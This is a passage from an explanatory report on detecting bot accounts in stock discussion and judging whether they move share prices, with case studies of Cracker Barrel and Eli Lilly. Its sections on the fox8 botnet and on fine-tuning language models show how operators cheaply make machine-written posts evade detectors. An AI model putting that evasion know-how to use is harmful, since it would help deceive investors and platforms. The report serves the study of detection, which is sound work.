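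Other group methods compare what accounts write. Neela's system takes up to 200 posts about a stock, measures how similar the wording is in each pair, and calculates a coordination score, which is the proportion of pairs that are nearly identical. If 40 of 200 posts are copies of one message, 780 of the 19,900 pairs match, so the score is only 3.9 percent even though a fifth of the posts are copies.

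People also copy each other without coordinating, as when hundreds of investors paste the same headline about a takeover. Even clearly coordinated accounts may be run by people posting by hand.

### What language models changed

Copied text is a less useful clue now that language models can reword the same claim a thousand times for an operator. The best-known early example is fox8, a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), the accounts posted machine-written text and stolen images, replied to and reposted each other, and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. Their coordination exposed them, but programs for detecting machine-written text could not tell them from people.

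The researchers first identified the fox8 accounts from messages that revealed the use of AI, such as a chatbot's refusal that the software had posted by mistake. The search would have missed an operator who filtered out these messages, so the fox8 accounts may be easier to recognise than those of more careful operators.

There are two main ways to detect machine-written text. One uses a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The other trains a classifier on examples of both. Short posts are difficult for either method.

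Trokhymovych and colleagues tested both approaches in June 2026. They collected 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, including English-language forums about finance. Language models wrote replacements that imitated each user's style and interests. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written post higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

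The best new classifier scored 0.97 on imitation posts that researchers had generated themselves, but none of the new classifiers scored above 0.72 on real posts from the fox8 data, where existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62. High accuracy on generated examples is therefore a poor guide to performance on a real network. Trokhymovych and colleagues also averaged the scores of each account's posts, which lets some errors cancel out, and they report that this method identifies AI-run accounts with high accuracy.

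Bot operators can make detection much harder at little cost. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, none of them about shares. A classifier recognised posts from standard models with up to 99 percent accuracy. Detection accuracy fell sharply after the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 800 or 2,000 real tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours.

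Fine-tuning also removed obvious signs of machine writing. The standard version of GPT-4o nearly always used more emojis than people did, but after fine-tuning there was almost no difference. When 250 people tried to tell whether a person or a machine had written each post, they were right only 54 percent of the time for the fine-tuned model.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) argues that detectors should combine what an account writes with how it behaves, because most existing methods rely too heavily on language. Montti (2026) reports in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* that X posted updates over 24 hours in July on how chatbot spam was evolving and how the company was countering it.

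Even a perfect text detector would not be a bot detector, since people also post AI-written text and many bots only repost.

### Why many flagged accounts belong to people

A detector that is right most of the time can be wrong about half of the accounts it flags. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90 percent of the bots but wrongly flags 5 percent of the human accounts.

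| | Bots | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged as bots | 450 | 475 | 925 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged accounts, or about 49 percent, are bots. People outnumber bots 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many mistakes. If only 0.5 percent of accounts were bots, about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would be bots.

The detector also overstates how common bots are, because it flags 9.25 percent of accounts when only 5 percent are bots. Researchers who know its error rates can correct for this:

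true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5 percent. If the detector had flagged only 5 percent of accounts, the corrected share would be zero, because it would flag that many accounts even if none were bots.

False positives matter much less in a group that consists mostly of bots. If the same error rates applied to the accounts behind the largest bursts of stock discussion, a flagged share of 71 percent would imply that about 78 percent were bots. However, a detector may make more mistakes in that group, particularly if the people in it also repost heavily.

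Counting posts instead of accounts can increase the error caused by mistaking people for bots. The people flagged by mistake under activity rules are those who post the most, so a few of them can add thousands of posts to the bot total.

### How labelling errors distort price studies

Random errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If a detector counts too many bot posts on some days and too few on others, for reasons unrelated to the market, some days that appear to have heavy bot activity will actually have had little. In a simple regression with the number of bot posts as its only explanatory variable:

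estimated effect = true effect × V ÷ (V + E)

If the errors in the daily count of bot posts have the same variance as the true count, the study finds half the true effect on average. The weak link between bots and the returns of FTSE 100 companies could therefore partly reflect poor detection.

If detection errors increase with the amount of news, bots can appear to move prices when they don't. The next example uses the same detector, now applied to individual posts, on a quiet day and on a day with major company news.

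| | Quiet day | News day |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by people | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts by bots | 50 | 50 |
| People's posts wrongly flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Bot posts correctly flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Measured bot posts | 95 | 545 |

The measured number of bot posts rises almost sixfold, although the real number stays the same. Investors also trade more on the news day, so a study would find heavy trading whenever measured bot activity was high, even if the bots had no effect on trading.

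Because the detector's error rates are the same on both days in this example, a study can remove most of the false effect by controlling for the number of human posts, as the FTSE 100 study did. This works less well if the rate of false flags rises on days with more news. Rules that flag accounts for posting often are especially prone to this problem, because an investor who normally posts twice a day may post 15 times during a takeover battle.

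The FTSE 100 study reduced the problem by judging each account on all its active days, but a person who tweeted heavily during a crisis and at no other time could still count as a bot.

### Scarce data and uncertain labels

To measure error rates in current stock discussion, researchers need recent data and a set of accounts they know to be automated or human, and both are hard to get. Trokhymovych and colleagues write that platforms are making it difficult to obtain the account data that older detectors used. The Reddit messages they used date from 2018 or earlier. Dawkins and colleagues used tweets from academic collections made before Twitter began charging for research access. Neela could not get Reddit data for 2021 and used artificial data instead.

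The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that EU law requires. Even with full access to public posts, outsiders would rarely know for certain who or what wrote them.

Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for verified labels. The fox8 labels came from accounts that exposed themselves, so they represent careless operators. Platform suspensions depend on the platform's own rules and methods. Human judgement is unreliable, as the experiments with fine-tuned models show. A detector's published accuracy measures how often it agrees with labels like these, which may be wrong. Without verified labels, it is also hard to choose between competing estimates, such as those for bot activity in the 2025 controversy over the logo of Cracker Barrel, a US restaurant chain.

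### X's report of a 200,000-account bot farm

Platforms can see evidence that outsiders can't, including IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections between accounts (DiResta, 2026, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*). If 300 accounts praising the same small stock all log in from one phone, the platform has strong evidence of a common operator, even if their posts differ.

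On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including claims that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The announcement did not concern share prices, but outsiders would face the same obstacles in checking a similar report about stocks.

X did not name the accounts. It also gave no details about the operators, their links to China, the posts' reach or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. X called the accounts only "suspected Chinese", but some coverage sounded more certain, including Nitzberg's (2026) *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*.

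Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, did a partial check using an obscure hashtag from one of the screenshots X had published. He searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts and found 90 posts, all from January. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had received any engagement.

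Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts". This is probably close to the truth, but people can read a post without liking or answering it. His search also covered fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so it can't show whether people saw posts from the rest of the bot farm. He could check this much only because X had shown a searchable hashtag and Clemson had kept the deleted posts.

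Twitter used to share much more data. In October 2022 it gave researchers the posts of six fake networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. DiResta and her colleagues found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 percent, had received no likes. They could also check how the networks behaved and whether the evidence supported Twitter's claims about who ran them. Even Twitter's private data did not always show who ran a network or whether a government had directed it.

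### Detecting a false claim

Bot detectors examine an account's behaviour or style, but checking a claim requires knowing what happened. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether language models could recognise altered financial news without looking anything up. Its benchmark contains 1,826 pairs of paragraphs, one original and one altered. An AI model made the changes, and financial experts checked them. Some alterations reversed the direction of a claim or changed a number, such as raising revenue growth from 8 to 28 percent. Others exaggerated the tone or gave a false cause for an event.

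The 14 models did little better than guessing when given only one paragraph and asked whether it was true. Without worked examples, the best score was 53.6 percent, from a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, scored 45.7 percent. With a few examples, the highest score was 58.4 percent, although the paper elsewhere gives the best result as 56.7 percent.

The models did much better with the original paragraph beside the altered one, and GPT-5.2 scored 96.8 percent. However, this task was different because the models were told which paragraph was false and only had to identify which of the four kinds of change it contained. The high score shows that they could compare two texts, but it doesn't show that they could determine which one was true.

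The low scores on single paragraphs are also unsurprising. A company could plausibly report growth of 8 or 28 percent, and careful reading would not reveal which figure was correct. But some errors showed poor judgement. Models rejected some genuine forecasts because they were speculative and accepted a fabricated earnings report because it resembled a Reuters story. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they would usually need to check a company filing or another reliable source to catch a changed number.

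### Combining posts with market data

Neela's December 2025 system, AIMM, tries to detect manipulation by combining social media activity with price and trading data. It gives each stock a daily risk score:

risk = 0.25 × number of posts + 0.15 × positive tone + 0.20 × bot activity + 0.20 × coordination + 0.20 × unusual trading

The system converts each component to a scale from 0 to 1. It does not check whether any claim is true, so a crowd excited about accurate news could also produce a high score.

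The test covered 33 days of trading in individual stocks. Neela labelled three of them as manipulation, one each for GameStop, the cinema chain AMC and the software company BlackBerry, and the other 30 as normal. All three came from the 2021 surge in "meme stocks", when many ordinary investors openly encouraged each other to buy. The AMC label came from online community reports, not a regulator, so even three may overstate the number of confirmed cases.

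AIMM detected none of the three events at the default cut-off of 0.5 in its main historical test, but it detected all three at the same cut-off in a second test using logged predictions. Neela attributes the difference to the period scored and how the system logged its predictions, but such different results for the same events give little reason to trust either.

Some of the historical results also contradict each other. Neela reports that a cut-off of 0.2 separated all three manipulation days from all 30 normal ones. That should give a perfect ranking score of 1, but the paper gives 0.99. It also lists risk scores of 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46 for the three days, yet reports that a cut-off of 0.3 caught only one of them.

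The normal days may have made the test too easy. The nine that the paper lists individually are all for Apple or Amazon in 2024, and a detector could tell these from GameStop in January 2021 without detecting manipulation.

AIMM's early warnings about GameStop are even weaker evidence. Neela created the artificial Reddit data to match published descriptions of the episode and chose the system's settings with the episode in mind. In a separate comparison on GameStop data, a simple rule based only on prices and trading scored 0.86, while AIMM scored 0.65. Neela argues that AIMM's advantage was that it gave a warning nine days before the peak, but that warning depended partly on the artificial posts.

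Neela presents AIMM as a prototype to help human analysts and says a proper test would need at least 100 labelled events. It would also need far more normal days. Even with no false alarms in 30 normal days, the actual rate could be almost 10 percent. At that rate, a regulator monitoring 5,000 stocks would get nearly 500 false alarms every trading day.

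## Separating the effect of bots from ordinary news

Bots tend to be busiest when there is real news, so even a perfect bot detector could not show whether they had moved a share price. In August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a new logo, people and bots attacked the logo online, and the company's shares fell sharply. There is good evidence for each of these events, but much less that the bots caused the fall.

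### The logo and the share price

Cracker Barrel has about 660 country-style restaurants, and its old logo showed a man in overalls leaning on a barrel. Durbin (2025), in *Cracker Barrel’s inconvenient fact*, reports that the company mentioned the plainer new logo in the fourth paragraph of a press release about its autumn menu. The share prices in the table come from Durbin and from CBS News' *Cracker Barrel loses almost $100 million in value as stock plunges*.

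| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18–19 August | Cracker Barrel announces the new logo |
| 19–20 August | Accounts run by people attack the logo as "woke", and bots repeat the criticism |
| 21 August | The shares fall from $59.02 to as low as $50.27, then close at $54.80, down 7.2 percent |
| 22 August | The shares close at $54.40 |
| 25 August | The company says it could have handled the change better |
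| 26 August | President Trump calls for the old logo in the morning, and the company restores it that evening |
| 27 August | The shares rise 8 percent to $62.33, above their price before the announcement |

Cracker Barrel's shares were already falling before the company announced the logo. *Cracker Barrel sinks on logo backlash* (2025), from the financial website Investing.com, reported that 21 August was the fifth losing day in a row, so the run began on Friday 15 August. The largest fall, on 21 August, came at least two days after the announcement, so investors seem to have reacted more to the backlash, or to something else that happened that day, than to the logo itself.

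Part of the rebound also came earlier than the table suggests. An 8 percent rise to $62.33 implies a close of about $57.70 on 26 August, 6 percent above the previous Friday's close. About two-fifths of the recovery therefore came before the company dropped the new logo, perhaps because investors expected it to do so after Trump joined the critics. The shares also responded quickly to the decision itself, rising as much as 7.4 percent before the market opened the next morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025).

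### Conflicting counts of the bots

PeakMetrics, a company that analyses online conversations, examined 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and flagged 44.5 percent as likely automated. It flagged 24 percent of the approximately 2 million posts from 19 August to 5 September. Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis* puts the figure at 21 percent of the profiles in the discussion. Cracker Barrel's consultants put the bot share at 32 to 37 percent.

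These figures may conflict less than they appear to, because Cyabra counted profiles and PeakMetrics counted posts. If each fake profile posted twice as often as each real one, 21 percent of profiles would produce about 35 percent of the posts, which is within the consultants' range. If the fake profiles posted three times as often, they would produce about 44 percent, close to PeakMetrics' first-day figure of 44.5 percent. The later drop to 24 percent suggests that people joined the discussion faster than bots did as the story became national news.

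However, the companies also used different definitions and software, and all their estimates depend on detectors that can mistake people for bots. PeakMetrics treats repeated wording as a clear sign of automation. It found that 70 percent of posts calling for a boycott used identical phrasing, but it flagged only 49 percent of all the boycott posts as likely automated. At least 21 percent of the boycott posts therefore used identical phrasing without being flagged, probably because many people were copying a slogan.

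Calls for a boycott were also a small part of the early discussion, making up about 1,000 of the 52,000 posts according to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*. The article reports PeakMetrics' finding that people made the earliest complaints and bots then amplified them.

None of the estimates includes a baseline, such as the bot share of discussion about Cracker Barrel in an ordinary month. If bots normally write 20 percent of posts about restaurant chains, a 24 percent share over 18 days would be unremarkable, although 44.5 percent on the first day would still stand out.

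### Why the fall cannot be assigned to the bots

Cyabra reports that the shares lost 10.5 percent of their value, or about $100 million, between 20 and 22 August, when the fake profiles were most active. Based on closing prices, they fell 7.8 percent over those dates. With about 22 million shares, that is a loss of roughly $103 million, while a 10.5 percent fall would have been about $140 million. Cyabra may have measured the percentage from an earlier, higher price.

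Cyabra's evidence that the profiles contributed to the fall is that they were active when the price fell. The bots' 44.5 percent share of posts doesn't measure their share of the fall, because one post by the president may affect the price more than a thousand posts that nobody reads. The bots' effect is the difference between the actual price and the price if the announcement, the human anger and the news coverage had all happened without them, but nobody can observe the second price.

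Cracker Barrel's logo change was real news that gave investors reason to worry. In September the company told investors that restaurant traffic had been down 1 percent in early August, before the announcement, and 8 percent afterwards (Durbin, 2025, *Cracker Barrel sees lower sales, weaker customer traffic ahead in coming year*). Anyone who sold in August because they expected the chain to lose customers was right, whether or not bots had exaggerated the anger.

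Bots could have contributed to that loss of customers by making the controversy more visible to journalists and politicians, whose comments then persuaded people to eat elsewhere. In that case the bots would have lowered the share price by damaging the business, and there would have been no reason to expect a quick recovery. But Cyabra counted only 3,268 direct responses from real profiles to the fake ones, in a discussion of about 2 million posts. Its figure of 4.45 million counts potential views, so far fewer people could have seen the posts.

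The business was also weak before the logo changed. Customer traffic had fallen 16 percent since 2019, and annual profit had dropped from $99 million in 2023 to $40.9 million in 2024. In Kellogg Insight's *When a Rebrand Meets Backlash* (2025), the marketing professor Timothy Calkins points out that the share price had been slumping for five years. Investors already knew all this, so it can't explain why the shares fell on 21 August, though it may explain why investors had little patience for another mistake.

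Cracker Barrel's management had also long been fighting the investor Sardar Biglari, who once owned nearly 20 percent of the company's shares. In August, Steak 'n Shake, a restaurant chain that Biglari's company owns, shared a critical post and added "Fire the CEO!". *Cracker Barrel’s first rebrand in nearly 50 years backfired* (Lake, 2025) quotes the original post, which said that Cracker Barrel had "lost its soul". Fortune (2025) reports that by September Biglari was using the logo in his campaign against the board.

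That is an opinion, as were most of the posts these reports describe. Cyabra calls the activity disinformation, but the themes it lists are mainly that the company had betrayed tradition and that its chief executive was a poor leader. The closest thing to a factual claim was a prediction that the shares would crash and restaurants would soon close nationwide. Even if bots did lower the share price, they would have done so mostly by amplifying anger, with little misinformation.

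### News, feedback and selection

News can make bot activity and share prices correlate even when bots have no effect on prices, which is called confounding. Suppose bad news lowers a company's share price by 2 percent on average, and comes out on 60 percent of days with heavy bot posting but only 10 percent of other days. Average returns will then be 1 percentage point lower on days with heavy bot posting (2 × (0.6 − 0.1)). A researcher who ignored the news would attribute that whole difference to bots.

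Bots may also post because a price has moved. The brokerage app Robinhood automatically alerts customers when a share they own or follow moves 5 percent in a day, according to the accounting researcher Moss. These alerts aren't social media posts, but a bot that lists the day's biggest fallers responds to prices in the same way. At Cracker Barrel, the $100 million fall itself became news and gave accounts something new to post about.

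When US President Donald Trump tweeted about a company, he was mostly commenting on events that investors already knew about, according to *Heroes, just for one day* (Machus, Mestel and Theissen, 2022). The paper examined 99 such occasions. The average abnormal return, regardless of direction, was 1.2 percent on the day of the tweet and 1.3 percent on the day before. News coverage and Google searches had also increased before he tweeted.

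Human and bot posts usually rise together, which makes it hard to measure their effects separately. If a regression includes only these two factors, and r is the correlation between them, the uncertainty in each estimate grows by:

1 ÷ √(1 − r²)

In the study of FTSE 100 companies, the correlation was 0.73, which makes the uncertainty 1.46 times as large as it would be with no correlation. Researchers therefore need about twice as much data for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.95, they need about ten times as much.

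Controlling for the number of human posts can also hide a real effect of bots. If bots make a topic visible, people may start posting about it, and investors may react to those posts. A regression that holds human posts constant would leave out this part of the bots' influence. But if people start the discussion and bots join in, as PeakMetrics found for Cracker Barrel, leaving out human posts would overstate the bots' influence. The right choice depends on whether bots or people started the discussion, which daily totals rarely show.

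Cracker Barrel became a well-known bot case partly because its shares fell. Suppose bots attack companies 2,000 times a year without affecting any share price. If those companies' shares each move by 7 percent or more on one day in 200, about ten attacks a year would still coincide with a move that large. Companies that sell bot detection could publicize those ten, and few people would hear about the other 1,990.

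### Eli Lilly and the free-insulin tweet

On 10 November 2022, someone impersonating the American drug company Eli Lilly tweeted that insulin was now free. Twitter had just begun selling its blue check mark for $8 a month. The mark had previously shown that an account was authentic, and *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that more than half of the Americans surveyed still thought it required proof of identity. Lilly's shares fell, and many people on Twitter concluded that the fake tweet had cost the company billions of dollars. The tweet came from a single account, and nothing suggests that a bot network was involved.

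The timing doesn't fit that conclusion well. 340B Report, a drug-pricing news site, puts the tweet at 1:36 pm in New York on Thursday, almost two and a half hours before the market closed. Lilly apologised for the confusion late that afternoon. *A fake Eli Lilly tweet drove its stock down* (Mendoza, 2022) reports that the shares fell by more than 5 percent on Friday, after the correction. They were down only 2.2 percent that morning, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Eli Lilly Dives After Fake Twitter Account Promises Free Insulin*. If investors had believed the tweet, the shares should have fallen on Thursday and recovered once Lilly denied it.

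Other accounts give a different order of events. According to 340B Report, the shares fell from about $360 to $346 within 20 minutes of the tweet, but this appears to be Friday's fall assigned to the wrong day. Xiao and colleagues write that Lilly had lost billions in value by the time Twitter removed the fake account, about eight hours after the tweet, but that was about 9:30 pm on Thursday, before Friday's fall. They add in a footnote that it is difficult to establish whether the tweet caused the fall.

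Lilly's competitors fell by similar amounts. Mendoza reports that Novo Nordisk lost about 5.1 percent and Sanofi about 4.5 percent, an average of 4.8 percent. If Lilly's fall was a little over 5 percent, less than half a percentage point of it was specific to Lilly. The S&P 500 had jumped 5.5 percent on Thursday after good inflation figures, and investors may have moved money out of drug companies, whose shares they often hold for safety.

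The competitors' losses do not rule out an effect from the tweet, because these three companies make almost all the insulin sold in the United States. The tweet revived anger about the price of insulin, and investors may have feared new price controls on all three. A better comparison would use large drug companies that don't sell insulin. If their shares also fell by about 5 percent, the tweet probably had little effect.

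That week, a fake account also announced that the defence company Lockheed Martin was halting weapons sales to several countries, including the United States, and the company's shares fell by more than 5 percent (Mollman, 2022, *No, insulin is not free*). According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, other users quickly pointed out that defence shares in general were down.

### How many events a study needs

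Share prices move so much on ordinary days that a moderate effect from bots is easy to miss. If a share's daily abnormal returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent, a single day's abnormal return has to exceed about 3.9 percent (1.96 × 2) in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even with nothing unusual happening, the share's abnormal return would be that large on about 5 percent of trading days, or 12 or 13 days a year.

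Cracker Barrel's 7.2 percent fall easily passes the test at 2 percent volatility, and it would still pass at 3 percent, where the threshold is 5.9 percent. But the test can only show that 21 August was an unusual day, not whether bots, angry customers or something else made it unusual.

Averaging many events makes a small effect easier to find. The number of events needed is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × volatility ÷ effect)²

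The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning the study would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. A study of shares with 2 percent volatility needs about 217 independent events to detect an average effect of 0.38 percent, which was Pearson's abnormal return on the day bots surged.

| Average effect | Events needed at 2% volatility | Events needed at 5% volatility |
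|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 31 | About 196 |
| 0.38% | About 217 | About 1,360 |
| 0.1% | About 3,140 | About 19,600 |

The small stocks that bots are most likely to affect are also the most volatile, so detecting an effect in them requires far more events unless that effect is also much larger.

The events also have to be independent, but bot surges often aren't. If 217 events come in groups of ten that share the same news, and returns within each group have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 77 independent events (217 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)). A study would then need more than 600 such events to match the power of 217 independent ones.

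However many events a study includes, confounding remains.

### Minute-by-minute timing

Measuring prices over minutes instead of days can reduce both problems. Volatility grows with the square root of time, and a US trading day has 390 minutes, so a share with 2 percent daily volatility has about 0.23 percent over five minutes (2 × √(5 ÷ 390)). If a post had its whole effect of 0.38 percent within five minutes, about three events would be enough to detect the effect, compared with 217 using daily data. Less unrelated news also comes out in five minutes than in a day.

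Machus and colleagues used this approach on 29 of Trump's tweets about companies. In the minute Trump posted a negative tweet, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.21 percent, and trading stayed unusually heavy for more than ten minutes. Positive tweets had no clear effect on prices. Trump was president-elect or president at the time and had tens of millions of followers, so a new bot account would presumably have a far smaller effect.

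The method assumes that nobody else published the same information in the same few minutes. It also requires the time of the first post anywhere, including in private chats. In April 2025, share prices began to rise before the earliest known post of the false tariff headline. The method doesn't suit gradual campaigns. The closest published work on bots is the five-minute analysis of FTSE 100 companies, which found no significant link with returns.

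### Outages and takedowns

Twitter outages interrupt posting for reasons that usually have nothing to do with any company's prospects. Rakowski, Shirley and Stark (2021) combined records of official outages with more than 21 million tweets about companies. They found that Twitter influenced trading, especially in small, little-known stocks that individual investors traded. This is good evidence that social media can affect trading, but an outage stops people, journalists and bots from posting at the same time, so it can't show how much of the effect came from bots.

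An outage can also free up investors' time. In *News or noise*, Brown, Elliott and colleagues found that trading rose by about 5 percent on days when the internet service for BlackBerry phones failed. Without social networks to distract them, some people apparently paid more attention to their investments. A fall in trading during a Twitter outage could therefore understate the platform's influence, because the extra free time raises trading.

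*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares 21 ChatGPT outages with the same five-minute periods on the previous five trading days, for the same stocks. This controls for regular daily patterns, such as busy openings and quiet lunchtimes, and for lasting differences between companies. Researchers could use the same design to study failures that affect only bots. The study of CAPTCHA breakdowns is the closest existing example, because a breakdown makes automated posting easier while leaving people's access mostly unchanged.

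A mass removal of bots would provide an even more direct test. Researchers would compare stocks that had attracted many bots with similar stocks that had attracted few, before and after the removal. If average daily price swings shrank from 3.0 to 2.6 percent in the first group and from 2.0 to 1.9 percent in the second, the estimated effect of removing the bots would be a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the removal. Chen used Twitter's crackdown around the start of 2019 in this way, but measured stocks' exposure using posts by people as well as bots. For a stronger test, the platform would need to publish which accounts it removed and when.

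### Posts sent to the wrong ticker

Sometimes people buy the wrong stock because its name or ticker resembles another company's. In January 2021 Elon Musk told his Twitter followers to use Signal, a messaging app. Shares in Signal Advance, a tiny medical technology company with no connection to the app, rose from about 60 cents to nearly $39 within days. The tweet wasn't about Signal Advance, so the rise can't have been a response to the company's prospects. The attention came from a celebrity and not from bots, and later buyers may have been chasing the rise itself, but the case shows that attention alone can move a very small stock.

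Researchers could look for bots that make the same kind of mistake, such as attaching one company's cashtag to posts about another. This works only if the mistake is unrelated to the wrongly tagged company's own news. No published study seems to have used this method to measure the effect of bots. Cashtag piggybacking is similar because the posts gave no news about the obscure companies. However, the operators may have chosen those companies because their shares were already moving, or because the operators were buying the shares themselves.

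### Matched control stocks

To estimate how a share price might have moved without the posts, researchers compare it over the same days with the price of a control stock. They choose a company of similar size, industry, volatility and recent returns that did not attract bots. When matching on many characteristics, researchers often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated chance that a company with those characteristics would attract bots. *Firms’ Tweets and Stock Price Discovery* uses this method to match companies that use Twitter with similar ones that don't, so its score estimates the chance of using Twitter instead.

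Matching works only if the two companies don't differ in any important way that wasn't measured. Another restaurant chain would be a good control for changes in food prices or consumer spending, but a poor one for the reaction to Cracker Barrel's new logo, because the other chain had no similar controversy. The ideal control would be a chain with an equally unpopular new logo and no bots posting about it. Competitors may also gain the customers that the attacked company loses, which would raise their share prices and make the effect of the posts look too large.

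### Linking accounts to trades

The most direct evidence would show which investors saw a bot's posts and what they bought or sold next. Platforms record who saw each post, and brokers record trades. Investigators have linked accounts to trades in individual fraud cases, but no published study seems to have linked the accounts that saw a bot network's posts to their owners' trades.

Even with linked records, researchers would have trouble telling whether a bot's post led someone to trade. People who follow $TSLA are more likely than others to see a bot's post about Tesla, and also more likely to trade the shares anyway. A platform could create similar groups to compare by hiding suspected bot posts from randomly chosen users. If the users who could still see the posts then bought more of the stock than those who couldn't, bots would be the likely explanation.

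Robinhood alerts users when a stock moves 5 percent. The news behind a 5.1 percent move is probably similar to the news behind a 4.9 percent move, so a sudden jump in trading at the 5 percent threshold would suggest that the alert caused it. Researchers could make the same comparison for social media bots that post whenever a price crosses a fixed limit, if they knew the limit.

### What a reversal can show

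A price move that had no basis should later reverse. Machus and colleagues apply this test to Trump's tweets. Shares rose 0.7 percent on the day of a positive tweet and lost the entire gain within three days, which fits a temporary burst of attention.

But a price can also reverse because the facts changed. Cracker Barrel's shares fell when the company seemed committed to an unpopular logo and rose when it dropped it. Both moves could have been reasonable responses to real news, even though the price ended up above where it started.

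Some apparent price reversals come from how people trade very small stocks. If dealers buy a share at $1.00 and sell it at $1.05, the last recorded price rises 5 percent when an investor buys and falls back when the next one sells, even though nobody's opinion of the company has changed.

A price reversal should make it more likely, but not certain, that the original move was baseless. Suppose half of all sharp moves are baseless, and that 60 percent of the baseless ones reverse within a week, compared with 25 percent of the others. A reversal within a week then raises the chance that the move was baseless from 50 to about 71 percent (0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.125)). The real percentages are unknown and probably differ between a large company and a penny stock.

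The answer can also depend on when researchers stop measuring. On 27 August 2025 the fall in Cracker Barrel's shares looked like a brief overreaction. Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Stock Tumbles and CEO Is in Hot Seat* (2025) reported that by 6 November the shares were down about 32 percent for the year, which implies a price of roughly $35. Someone who had sold at $54.40 during the backlash would have avoided a much larger loss. In July 2026, Revell reported in *New CEO inherits Cracker Barrel still recovering from rebrand backlash* that customer traffic and the share price were improving, though sales remained below the previous year's. Much else had happened to the company by then, so the later prices cannot show whether the fall in August 2025 was justified.
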